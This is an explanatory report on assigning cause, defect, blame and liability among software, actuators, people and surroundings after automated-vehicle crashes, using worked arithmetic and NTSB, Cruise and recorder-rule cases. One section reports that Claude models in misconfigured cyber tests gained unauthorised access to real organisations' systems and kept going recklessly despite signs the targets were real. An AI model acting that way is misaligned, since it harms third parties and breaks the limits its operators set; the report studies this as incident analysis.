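# Attributing Blame Among Model, Actuator and Environment After AI Incidents

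## What has to be decided after the incident?

When a machine under software control injures someone, the injured person, the company that built the machine, the insurers, the regulator and sometimes a prosecutor want an attribution, a finding about which parts or parties caused the incident and to what degree. Attribution is harder when the machine has a learned controller, a control program whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, because there may be no faulty line of code to find. Crashes of automated cars provide the richest record. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the person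 in the driver's seat, Uber, the pedestrian and the state of Arizona had all contributed.

### The control loop

An automated car senses, decides, acts and senses again, many times a second. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical arrangement as a pipeline. Cameras capture colour and texture, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar detects the range and speed of objects even in bad weather. Perception software turns this raw data into objects with positions and velocities, such as a van at the kerb or a pedestrian walking left. Prediction software forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning software picks a path and a speed, and a final layer converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. The model is the learned software that turns sensor data into commands.

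The actuator is the hardware that carries out the command, such as brakes, steering or a motor. The car then slows or turns within an environment, which is everything outside the machine that affects the outcome, from the road surface and the weather to parked vehicles and other people. The sensors register the changed scene and the cycle starts again. In Apollo, the driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, most components run at least ten times a second and some run a hundred times, according to *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024). A single message from the planning component can contain more than a thousand numbers.

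Investigators can first use the loop to sort failures. *STPA Introduction* (2020), John Thomas's teaching slides on a hazard analysis method, separates unsafe commands from commands that never take effect. An unsafe command can come from a wrong internal picture of the situation, a flawed algorithm or a bad sensor reading. A sound command can fail because it never arrives, the receiving part does not respond to it, or the actuator breaks down.

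Many cars also have a human supervisor, who is in effect a second controller. In the products that Nebot and Berrio Perez call supervised driving, the driver chooses a destination and the car does all the driving, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take control instantly. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, say it is unrealistic to expect anyone to take over instantly.

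### Chains of modules and end-to-end networks

Engineers can build the software between sensors and actuators as a chain of modules, with separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control that pass messages to one another. In an end-to-end design, they instead train a single network to turn sensor data into a driving command or a planned path. An early example is ALVINN, a small neural network from 1989 that steered a vehicle using a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a laser range finder (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*). End-to-end designs took much longer to reach ordinary customers. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the turning point to 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with one network.

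Modular designs appeal to anyone who has to explain a crash, because the messages between modules can be traced. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the ability to pinpoint a malfunctioning module as the main advantage of modular design. But a module can send a bad message without being faulty itself. Kapse notes that if perception mislabels a traffic light, planning may do exactly what its programmers intended and still choose a path that leads to a collision. Wan and colleagues make the same point about a wrongly predicted path, because the prediction component may be at fault or may have worked correctly on a wrong label from perception. The planning component may also not be designed to handle a pedestrian who crosses mid-block. Failures involving more than one component seem to be common. According to *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*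 (2026), Timperley and colleagues studied 221 bugs in seven robotics systems and found that failures often spanned several components even when programmers could make the repair in a single file.

End-to-end training adjusts the whole network at once, working back from the error in the final output to the raw input. Individual stages may therefore have no specifications of their own to violate, so investigators have to look for causes further back, in the development process. *UniSTPA* (2025), a framework for analysing the safety of such systems, covers poor training data, wrong annotations and the network's architecture, as well as takeover prompts that reach the driver too late.

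The contrast is less sharp than the two names suggest. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many current end-to-end systems keep recognisable intermediate stages. One of them, UniAD, still detects objects, tracks them and predicts their movement, but its designers trained all these stages to serve the final plan. An investigator may therefore find a readable list of objects inside an end-to-end network, but the plan may not have depended on that list alone.

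### A car, a van and a pedestrian

A numerical example shows how the parts of the loop interact. A car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 28 m ahead and stays in the car's path. Without the van, the sensors would have had the pedestrian in view at 40 m. The car's model takes 1.0 second to react when it should take 0.5, and the brakes slow the car by 5 m/s² when they should slow it by 7.5.

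The situation is realistic. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened *Investigation PE26001* (2026). The figures for the car and the van, however, are invented.

The distance that the car needs in order to stop has two parts:

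stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The first term is the distance the car travels at full speed during the reaction time. The second is the braking distance, which is the braking time (speed divided by deceleration) multiplied by the average speed (half the starting speed). The formula is based on constant deceleration and leaves out the short time real brakes need to build up force.

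| Condition of the car | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7.5 m | 15 m | 22.5 m |
| Slow model only | 15 m | 15 m | 30 m |
| Weak brakes only | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 30 m |
| Both faults | 15 m | 22.5 m | 37.5 m |

A car with neither fault would have stopped 5.5 m short of the pedestrian. This car needed 37.5 m to stop but had only 28 m, so it hit the pedestrian. Without the van, it would have had 40 m and stopped 2.5 m short, despite both faults.

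### Cause, defect, blame and liability

People who argue about a collision like this one tend to treat four questions as one: what caused the harm, what was defective, who deserves blame and who must pay. Porter and colleagues separate most of these by drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished several senses of the word "responsible".

For causation, they require only that something was a cause of the harm, even if it was not the most important one. Physical events can qualify as well as people, so the slow model, the weak brakes and the van are all candidates. The usual check is the but-for test, under which something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works poorly when two faults are each enough to cause a collision.

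A defect is a shortfall against a standard. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires. Something can therefore cause an incident without being defective. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated car that braked to a halt inside a roundabout because a red truck ahead shared some visual features with a red traffic light. The software put the probability that braking was necessary at only about 0.2, but the threshold for braking was 0.1. The truck triggered the stop but was not defective. A defect may also play no part in an incident, as when a car with worn brakes is hit from behind while waiting at a junction. In the example of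 the car and the pedestrian, the arithmetic doesn't settle whether a reaction time of 1.0 second is a defect. That depends on what the public may expect of such a car, and half a second could simply be the developer's own target.

Only a person or an institution can be to blame. Porter and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they were a cause of it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. People deserve blame only if they also failed in a duty or fell short of an expected standard of care. A fleet manager who ignored warnings about the brakes might meet all these conditions. On this view, the model can be a cause but cannot be to blame, because an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise.

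Who must pay is a legal question, and the payer may have done nothing wrong. Under vicarious liability, for example, employers can owe damages for the wrongs of their employees. *What's my role?* (2024) gives this as a case of responsibility without any causal contribution, while Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability. The two positions are compatible if the employee must have caused the harm but the employer must pay for it. Causing harm is also not enough for liability. A claim in negligence, the most common kind of civil claim for accidental harm in countries such as Britain and the United States, also requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm of a sort that the duty was meant to cover.

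Mixing up these questions tends to hurt whoever was nearest the incident. Porter and colleagues describe how a human operator can become a "liability sink", the person who bears the legal consequences because they are the easiest to sue. The operator can also become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a wider failure because onlookers can most easily see that the operator failed to step in.

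### Prevention, repair and compensation

Investigators also have different purposes. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones. It does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. It issues a finding of probable cause, which is its official view of why an accident happened. In its guidance, the NTSB describes safety recommendations as the most important product of an investigation and allows them to address deficiencies not directly connected to the probable cause.

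Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a similar separation. Inspectors may try to determine what caused an incident, and may report findings from which a reader could infer blame, but they may not give an opinion on blame or liability. The official text still marks the section on the inspectors' purpose as "prospective", meaning that it is not yet in force. Causes and blame are hard to keep apart in practice, even when a statute separates them. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises people investigating patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because readers associate it so strongly with blame.

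Engineers who want to repair the software have a narrower aim. Wan and colleagues look for the one message that led to a violation, so that a company can quickly send the bug to the right developer. Feng and colleagues look for the smallest change of settings that would have prevented the accident. In the roundabout case, raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 was enough. An investigator concerned with prevention would also have to ask whether a car with the higher threshold still brakes for every real red light. In *STPA Day 2*, Thomas passes on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning about "root cause seduction," in which people settle on a single root cause, fix the symptom but not the process that produced it, and then have the same accident again.

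Compensation requires proof against a particular defendant. Under Article 10 of the European Union directive, the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, though courts may presume some of this in difficult cases. Engineers and judges can interpret the same evidence differently. If the developer ships an update after the crash that halves the model's reaction time, its engineers will regard the slow reaction as the fault they repaired. But under Article 7, a court cannot find the earlier version defective solely because a better one exists.

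In the case of the car and the van, an investigator concerned with prevention might recommend a lower speed past parked vehicles, which would have prevented the collision because even with both faults the car can stop within 28 m from about 12.4 m/s (45 km/h). A ban on parking at that spot would also have prevented it. The model's developer would work on the reaction time, because the brakes are outside its code. The pedestrian's lawyer would look for a defendant whose product had a defect that caused the injury. But the brake manufacturer can answer that the car would still have needed 30 m to stop with sound brakes, and the model's developer can say the same about a faster model.

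## How have investigators explained real incidents?

In March 2018 the NTSB opened investigations into two fatal crashes of cars under software control that happened five days apart. In both, the software made an error and the person in the driver's seat was distracted. The agency attributed the first crash, in Tempe, to the person's inattention, and the second, in Mountain View, California, to both the software and the driver.

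### Tempe, 2018

Uber's test car was a Volvo XC90 with the company's own sensors and driving software added. On the night of March 18, it was travelling at about 71 km/h when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road ahead, where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the final seconds from data the car had recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
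|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plan to steer around |
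| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way | Braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way | Alarm, gradual slowing planned |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally follow that lane. An unknown object had no goal and was treated as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions. It therefore detected the pedestrian for more than five seconds without identifying that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her measured speed, but only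 if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

Uber's emergency rules then used up most of the remaining time. The company defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber feared that false alarms would otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software could brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision, not just to soften the impact. Removing the delay alone might not have achieved much, because at 5 m/s³ the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and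 only 1.2 seconds were left. Uber later removed the delay, allowed braking to soften an impact and raised the limit on changes in deceleration to 20 m/s³.

The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not rank competing commands from the two systems. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them, mostly by giving her time to get clear, and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

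The NTSB found nothing wrong with the hardware. The car had recorded no sensor failures, and inspectors found no mechanical defects that could have affected it. Police calculated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so Uber's software, not the brakes, set the 7 m/s² limit.

The surroundings explained little either. It was dark, but there were street lights and nothing blocked the view. Investigators who visited at night could see much better than the car's video suggests. A brick pattern on the central strip looked like a footpath, although signs there prohibited crossing. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. The pedestrian had enough methamphetamine in her blood to indicate impairment, and she broke Arizona law by crossing where she did.

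The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds and about 74 m before the impact, with the pedestrian in plain view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. This estimate looks cautious. It seems to subtract the whole braking time from the time available, but a braking car covers only half as much ground as one at full speed in the same time. Using the stopping-distance formula, the driver would have had about 2.7 seconds.

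### Probable cause and the nearest human

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by the phone. It listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: weak risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, which is the loss of vigilance that comes from supervising a machine that rarely fails. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The probable cause statement does not mention the discarded positions, the suppressed braking or Volvo's disabled system. Investigators had criticised all three in the body of the report, but they expected errors from a system still under development and focused on whether Uber had enough safeguards around it.

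Critics of findings that fault the operator often call the operator a "moral crumple zone." The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term for people who are held responsible for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. They shield the technology and its maker from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from a crash.

The NTSB report itself contains much of the evidence for applying the idea to Tempe. Uber had made the operator its main safeguard in emergencies, and five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one. Supervisors rarely looked at recordings from the cameras pointed at operators. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The agency described prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and said that research consistently finds people very poor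 at monitoring automation. If the lapse was typical, Uber could have predicted it. Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg, who agreed with the finding, wrote in a separate statement that the whole crash was predictable and avoidable. The order of the causes may also have mattered to prosecutors, who charged the operator but not Uber.

There is also a good case for the finding. Elish's term fits best when the human could have done little, but this operator had enough time to brake and could have done so at any moment. The operator's job was to watch the road, and company rules prohibited using a phone while driving. The phone was streaming video for the entire trip, so the operator wasn't simply drifting off. A finding of probable cause is also not a finding of blame, and none of the agency's six recommendations concerned the operator's conduct. Two went to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to the association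 of state motor vehicle administrators, and one to Uber.

The evidence clearly supports calling the distraction a cause, but ranking it above Uber's decisions is harder to justify. Volvo's simulations suggest that leaving the factory braking on would probably have prevented the collision too, even with the operator looking at a phone.

### Mountain View, 2018

On the morning of March 23, a Tesla Model X was travelling south on Highway 101 with its Autopilot driver-assistance system controlling speed and steering. Near a junction, the car moved left out of its lane and into the gore, the triangle of paved ground between the main road and an exit lane. It hit the crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier at about 114 km/h. The impact tore off the front of the car, and two other vehicles then hit it. The driver, a 38-year-old man, died of his injuries.

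The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives a probable cause with two parts. Autopilot steered the car into the gore "due to system limitations", and the driver did not respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on the system. The report lists Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver's attention as a contributing factor.

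The NTSB named the software's error in its probable cause in the Tesla case but not in Tempe. One possible reason is that Tesla was selling a finished product to ordinary drivers, while Uber was testing a prototype with a paid supervisor. Another is that Autopilot actively steered towards the barrier, whereas Uber's software failed to respond to something in its way. But the agency did not give either explanation, and a different board could have named the software's error in Tempe or left it out in the Tesla case. Readers also tend to treat such statements as verdicts. The Almanac, a local news outlet, reported that the findings "place significant blame on Tesla".

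The crash cushion, a metal structure designed to collapse gradually and so slow a car down less violently, was already crushed when the Tesla hit it. According to the NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019), a Toyota Prius had hit it 11 days earlier at more than 120 km/h. The Highway Patrol attended that crash but did not report the damage to Caltrans, the state transport department. Caltrans workers noticed it eight days later, and their supervisor told them to put out cones and barricades until he could find a replacement. Caltrans's own rules allowed one week for such repairs, and it installed the new cushion three days after the Tesla driver's death.

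The Prius driver survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the lining of the aorta. The two crashes are unusually useful to compare because both cars hit the same barrier, and the Prius was going faster but hit it while the cushion still worked. The cars and their occupants were different, so this is not a controlled experiment. But the NTSB recovered data from the Prius showing that its driver experienced much lower forces, because the cushion spread the stop over a longer time.

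The agency listed the broken cushion as a contributor to the severity of the injuries but not to the crash, because a working cushion would not have kept the car in its lane. The same distinction matters for the car and the van. With sound brakes and a slow model, the car would still have hit the pedestrian, but at about 5.5 m/s instead of 9.7 m/s. The brake manufacturer can therefore defend itself against blame for the collision but not for the injuries. The cushion also shows why "environment" is not enough as a final answer. The damaged cushion was part of the environment, but it was still there because two public bodies had not followed their own procedures.

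### San Francisco, 2023

The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023 involved two events, a collision and a dragging. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the Carnegie Mellon University safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined the timelines in the two firms' reports and judged the car's performance more harshly than they had.

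An empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were crossing a junction side by side. A pedestrian was crossing against the signal at the far crosswalk. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. She re-entered the robotaxi's lane about 6.6 m ahead of the car, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The robotaxi sent its first braking command about half a second after she re-entered its lane and hit her at 30 km/h.

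Quinn Emanuel emphasised that the accident would not have happened but for the Nissan driver, who fled. Koopman calls this "narrowly true" but objects to ending the analysis there. The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. While she was in its lane, it sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h, because its learned prediction software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi's predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users.

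Exponent accepted some of this, although Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, reported its conclusion that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. In passages that Koopman cites from the same analysis, Exponent described the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter its lane as a contributing factor, and stated that braking at the moment she entered the lane would have avoided contact completely. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the standard of comparison. Exponent judged, reasonably, that a human could not have reacted in 0.78 seconds. Koopman replies that some human drivers would have braked earlier, on seeing someone stranded in the next lane. He also argues that the analysis switches between the standards of a very capable robot, an immature one and an ordinary driver.

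The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then drove off again with the pedestrian underneath, dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. Its collision software had recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one, and the car was programmed to pull over after a side impact. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software did not register this because it had the car's location wrong. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because a wheel began to slip against her body, which triggered a fault mode. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 m.

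The two accounts largely agree here. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. It identified no hardware or software failure and found no fault in the sensors or the maintenance, although the lidar could not detect most of the pedestrian's body so close to the car. Koopman takes the lack of a hardware or software failure as evidence of a design problem, because a system can meet its specification and still be unsafe if the specification does not cover someone trapped under the car. In Koopman's view, a robotaxi that has just hit something should wait for remote staff before it moves. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving.

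The Nissan driver was a but-for cause of both events, since neither would have happened without the first collision. But the pedestrian would have escaped the second set of injuries if the robotaxi had stayed where it was, and the decision to move was the robotaxi's alone. Treating the crash as a single event obscures this, along with the role of Cruise, which designed the automatic pull-over and was slow to disclose the dragging to regulators.

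Koopman had no independent data, and Cruise's published version of the Exponent analysis is heavily redacted. He advises readers to assume that both documents present the company as favourably as possible.

### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic, 2026

The same division between a system and its surroundings came up in 2026 in a case involving only software. Anthropic, an AI company, tests its Claude models on simulated cyberattacks before releasing them. The models were told they had no internet access, but some tests built by an outside partner were misconfigured and left them connected. Some of the models then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on July 30. At the time, the company considered them closer to operational failures than to model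 failures. In September, it published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and revised that view.

The earlier verdict had relied on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude wrote. The Tempe investigators had a similar problem with the car's human operator. She told them she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contained no record of any interaction at that time.

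Anthropic restarted the models from points in the recorded incidents and edited the evidence they saw, so that it did not have to rely on the models' own accounts. When Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, saw stronger signs that a system was real, it acknowledged possible harm more but changed its actions little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise them as real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing and that the model had pursued its task recklessly.

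The set-up contributed more in another case. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. The company had the same name as the fictional target, and the instructions did not specify which systems were in bounds. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A third model, used only for internal research, stopped once it realised that the systems were real, but it continued in most of the reruns, so stopping may have been luck.

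Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, which makes the misconfiguration a but-for cause. But it also holds that a model should behave acceptably when other protections fail. Some evidence suggests that the models also contributed to the outcome. In a recreation of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models under the same conditions. However, the recreation was a simulation, and the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in one.

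The revised verdict is more credible than the first because it is based on experiments and is less flattering to Anthropic's product, but it is still Anthropic's assessment of its own models. The company had not examined the fourth incident in the same depth, and it could not find a single root cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

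### Automated labels for 2,168 reports

Detailed investigations are slow and rare. The NTSB took 20 months to adopt its Tempe report, while companies in the United States send NHTSA many hundreds of crash reports a year. Silva, Yasmin and Shoker (2026), in *CRASH*, tried to automate the work. They gave a large language model 2,168 reports from 2021 to 2025, one at a time, and asked it to decide whether the automated vehicle had failed, choose a primary cause, name the subsystem at fault and judge whether the software had responded late. Each report took about 30 seconds.

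The model attributed 69% of the incidents to failures of the driving system, 27% to people and about 3% to the environment. Perception accounted for 1,245 cases, planning for 149 and control for 49. Hardware faults were rare. The model labelled the software's response as late in 57% of the reports.

These results are surprising given Uber's crash record. In the 18 months before Tempe, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while the software was driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. Rear-end collisions also make up about half of the incidents that Silva and colleagues analysed. Part of the explanation may be that the model was instructed to record a failure whenever an action of the moving vehicle had contributed to the incident. Under that instruction, a robotaxi that brakes correctly for a red light and is hit from behind counts as having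 failed, because its braking contributed to the collision.

To check the labels, five researchers from the authors' own group reviewed 50 cases. They judged the model right 86% of the time on whether the vehicle had failed, 84% on late responses, 76% on the primary cause and 46% on the subsystem. The scoring was generous, because an answer counted as correct if even one reviewer accepted it. The reviewers agreed with one another only 53 to 67% of the time, depending on the question.

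Silva and colleagues also scored a trivial method that always gave the most common answer, and its results raise more doubt about the headline figures. Always answering "system" was correct for the primary cause in only 42% of the reviewed cases, although the language model gave that answer in 69% of all reports. Always answering "perception" was correct for the subsystem in 22%, although the model chose it in 57%. The sample is small, and cases with too little information counted against the trivial method, so these gaps do not prove that the model was wrong that often. Still, the reviewers could confirm a perception failure in a far smaller share of cases than the totals imply.

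The data also have problems. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes NHTSA's warning that first reports may be incomplete and that several reports may describe the same crash. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) checked for duplicates before analysing part of the same database. Silva and colleagues describe removing reports with missing or redacted narratives but do not mention merging duplicates. Their data include 1,015 reports from Waymo about its Jaguar cars and another 172 about the same model from Transdev, a contractor that has supplied Waymo with vehicle operators, so some crashes may appear twice. Removing incomplete reports also left only 352 of 2,582 reports on driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot. The percentages therefore describe robotaxis much better than cars that people can buy.

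The labels are most useful for finding reports that deserve a closer look and least so for deciding which part of the software failed. The reviewers judged that up to 68% of the cases lacked the information to identify the subsystem definitively, because the narratives often omit timing, sensor behaviour and the software's internal decisions. In Tempe, investigators needed records of these details to discover that the software kept discarding the pedestrian's previous positions.

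## Was it the command, the brakes or the road?

When a car slows too little, its software may have commanded too little braking, its brakes may be faulty, or the road may have too little grip. Each explanation points to a different party: the developer of the model, whoever made or maintained the brakes, or perhaps the road authority. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what braking the software commanded, what the brakes did and how the car moved, but most cars record only part of this.

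### What the recorders hold

Almost every new car in the United States has an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of measurements when the car crashes. Federal rules do not require a recorder, but they set the minimum data that one must save. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the latest revision of those rules, lists the car's speed, the accelerator position and whether the brake was on. Recorders currently have to cover only the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. NHTSA research found that five seconds is often too short for crashes at junctions and crashes in which a car leaves the road. A 2024 rule extends the period to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. Manufacturers replied that they would need more memory and backup power, and NHTSA postponed the start by a year, to September 2028. The larger manufacturers have until September 2031 to make all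 their new cars comply.

Steering and anti-lock braking (ABS) are on a second list, which applies only to manufacturers that choose to record them. Brake pressure and wheel speed are on neither list.

The rule dates from 2006 and assumes a human driver. The brake entry shows whether someone pressed the pedal, and the accelerator entry shows how much acceleration the driver requested, according to the text on CustomsMobile, which republishes US regulations. If software brakes the car without moving the pedal, the recorder can comply with the rule and still show the brake as off. The rule does not require a record of what the software detected or commanded. NHTSA noted, in a study of what recorders contain beyond the minimum, that some manufacturers record whether driver-assistance features were active.

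A collision with a pedestrian may not trigger the recorder. It triggers when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or when an airbag or similar restraint fires. The car in the example hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. If the car weighs 2,000 kg and the pedestrian 80 kg, the impact slows the car by about 1.4 km/h, and braking at 5 m/s² slows it by another 2.7 km/h in the same 0.15 seconds. The total is about half the 8 km/h threshold.

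The timing is also imprecise. A reading labelled as one second before the crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before it and the crash itself. The slow model in the example reacts half a second late, which is within that tolerance.

Recorders for automated driving are meant instead to establish who was in control. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a time-stamped list of events, such as the system switching on or off, a takeover request, a driver override or the start of an emergency manoeuvre. The list can go back much further than a few seconds, because the entries are small and new ones replace the oldest only when the memory is full. But it does not show how hard the brakes worked. China's mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026 and also requires data on the car's movement and surroundings around the time of a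 collision. In the United States, a group within the engineering association IEEE urged NHTSA to adopt a standard for such recorders, but the agency left it out of the 2026 rule.

Developers' own logs usually have the most detail. In Tempe, Uber's logs went back further than the five seconds a federal recorder must cover, and they included what the software had detected. But developers largely decide what to log, and outsiders often need their help to decode it, so disputes over access can end up in court.

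A car's log and its recorder can each hold detail the other lacks, and both can contain errors. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) compares the two for a Tesla Model 3 that hit its owner's house in 2019. Tesla's log stored the speed once a second in steps of 0.05 mph, while the recorder stored it five times a second in steps of 1 mph. They mostly agreed, but the recorder did not record a brake application in the last half-second. In recorder reports from this and several other Model 3s, the acceleration had the wrong sign, so a car gaining speed appeared to be slowing down. The agency noticed because the acceleration contradicted the speed readings, and Tesla corrected the error.

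### Comparing the command with the motion

If the command is on record, an investigator can calculate what the car should have done next and subtract that from what it did. Engineers call the difference a residual. For a braking car, the prediction is

predicted speed = v − u × Δt

where v is the car's measured speed, u is the deceleration that the software commanded and Δt is a short interval of time. The car may fall short of the command for reasons inside or outside it, so the measured speed at the end of the interval is

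measured speed = v − (u − f − d) × Δt

Here f is the deceleration lost through a fault in the actuator, in this case the brakes, and d is the deceleration lost to a disturbance from outside, such as a slippery surface or a downhill slope. Subtracting the prediction from the measurement gives

residual = (f + d) × Δt

Suppose the software in the example commanded a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and the car achieved 5. Over a tenth of a second, the car should have lost 0.75 m/s but lost only 0.5. The residual is 0.25 m/s, so f + d = 2.5 m/s². This result fits faulty brakes on a good road (f = 2.5, d = 0), sound brakes on a bad road (f = 0, d = 2.5), or any mixture that adds up to 2.5. Further speed readings can't separate f from d, because each one gives only their sum.

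A residual also cannot reveal a bad command. If the software had commanded only 5 m/s² and the brakes had supplied it, the prediction would have matched the measurement, and the car would still have hit the pedestrian. The model's slow reaction leaves no residual either, because the software commands no braking during the extra half-second and the car does not brake. To find such errors, an investigator has to compare the command with what the situation required. In Tempe that comparison was enough, because Uber's software planned to slow down far too late.

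Small residuals may also be measurement error. The US rule allows a recorder's speed reading to be off by 1 km/h. Over a tenth of a second, the example's shortfall in braking is only 0.9 km/h, which an investigator could not distinguish from such an error. Over a full second it grows to 9 km/h, well above the allowed error. The car brakes for only about 1.05 seconds before it hits the pedestrian, so a recorder that takes two readings a second would measure its speed two or three times during braking. That is probably enough to show that the car slowed too little, but not how its deceleration changed.

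### Weak brakes or a wet road

The grip between tyres and road limits how hard any car can brake. On level ground, the largest possible braking force is the coefficient of friction, μ, multiplied by the car's weight. Dividing by the car's mass gives

maximum deceleration = μ × g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A car therefore needs a coefficient of at least 0.76 to slow at 7.5 m/s². With a coefficient of 0.51, which is plausible for a wet road, it cannot slow at more than 5 m/s², however good its brakes are. A hill is a less likely explanation. The car would have to be heading down a gradient of about 26% to lose 2.5 m/s², and anyone who visited the site would notice.

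Additional measurements can separate the brakes from the road. If p is the pressure in the brakes and k is the deceleration that each unit of pressure produces, then roughly

deceleration = the smaller of k × p and μ × g

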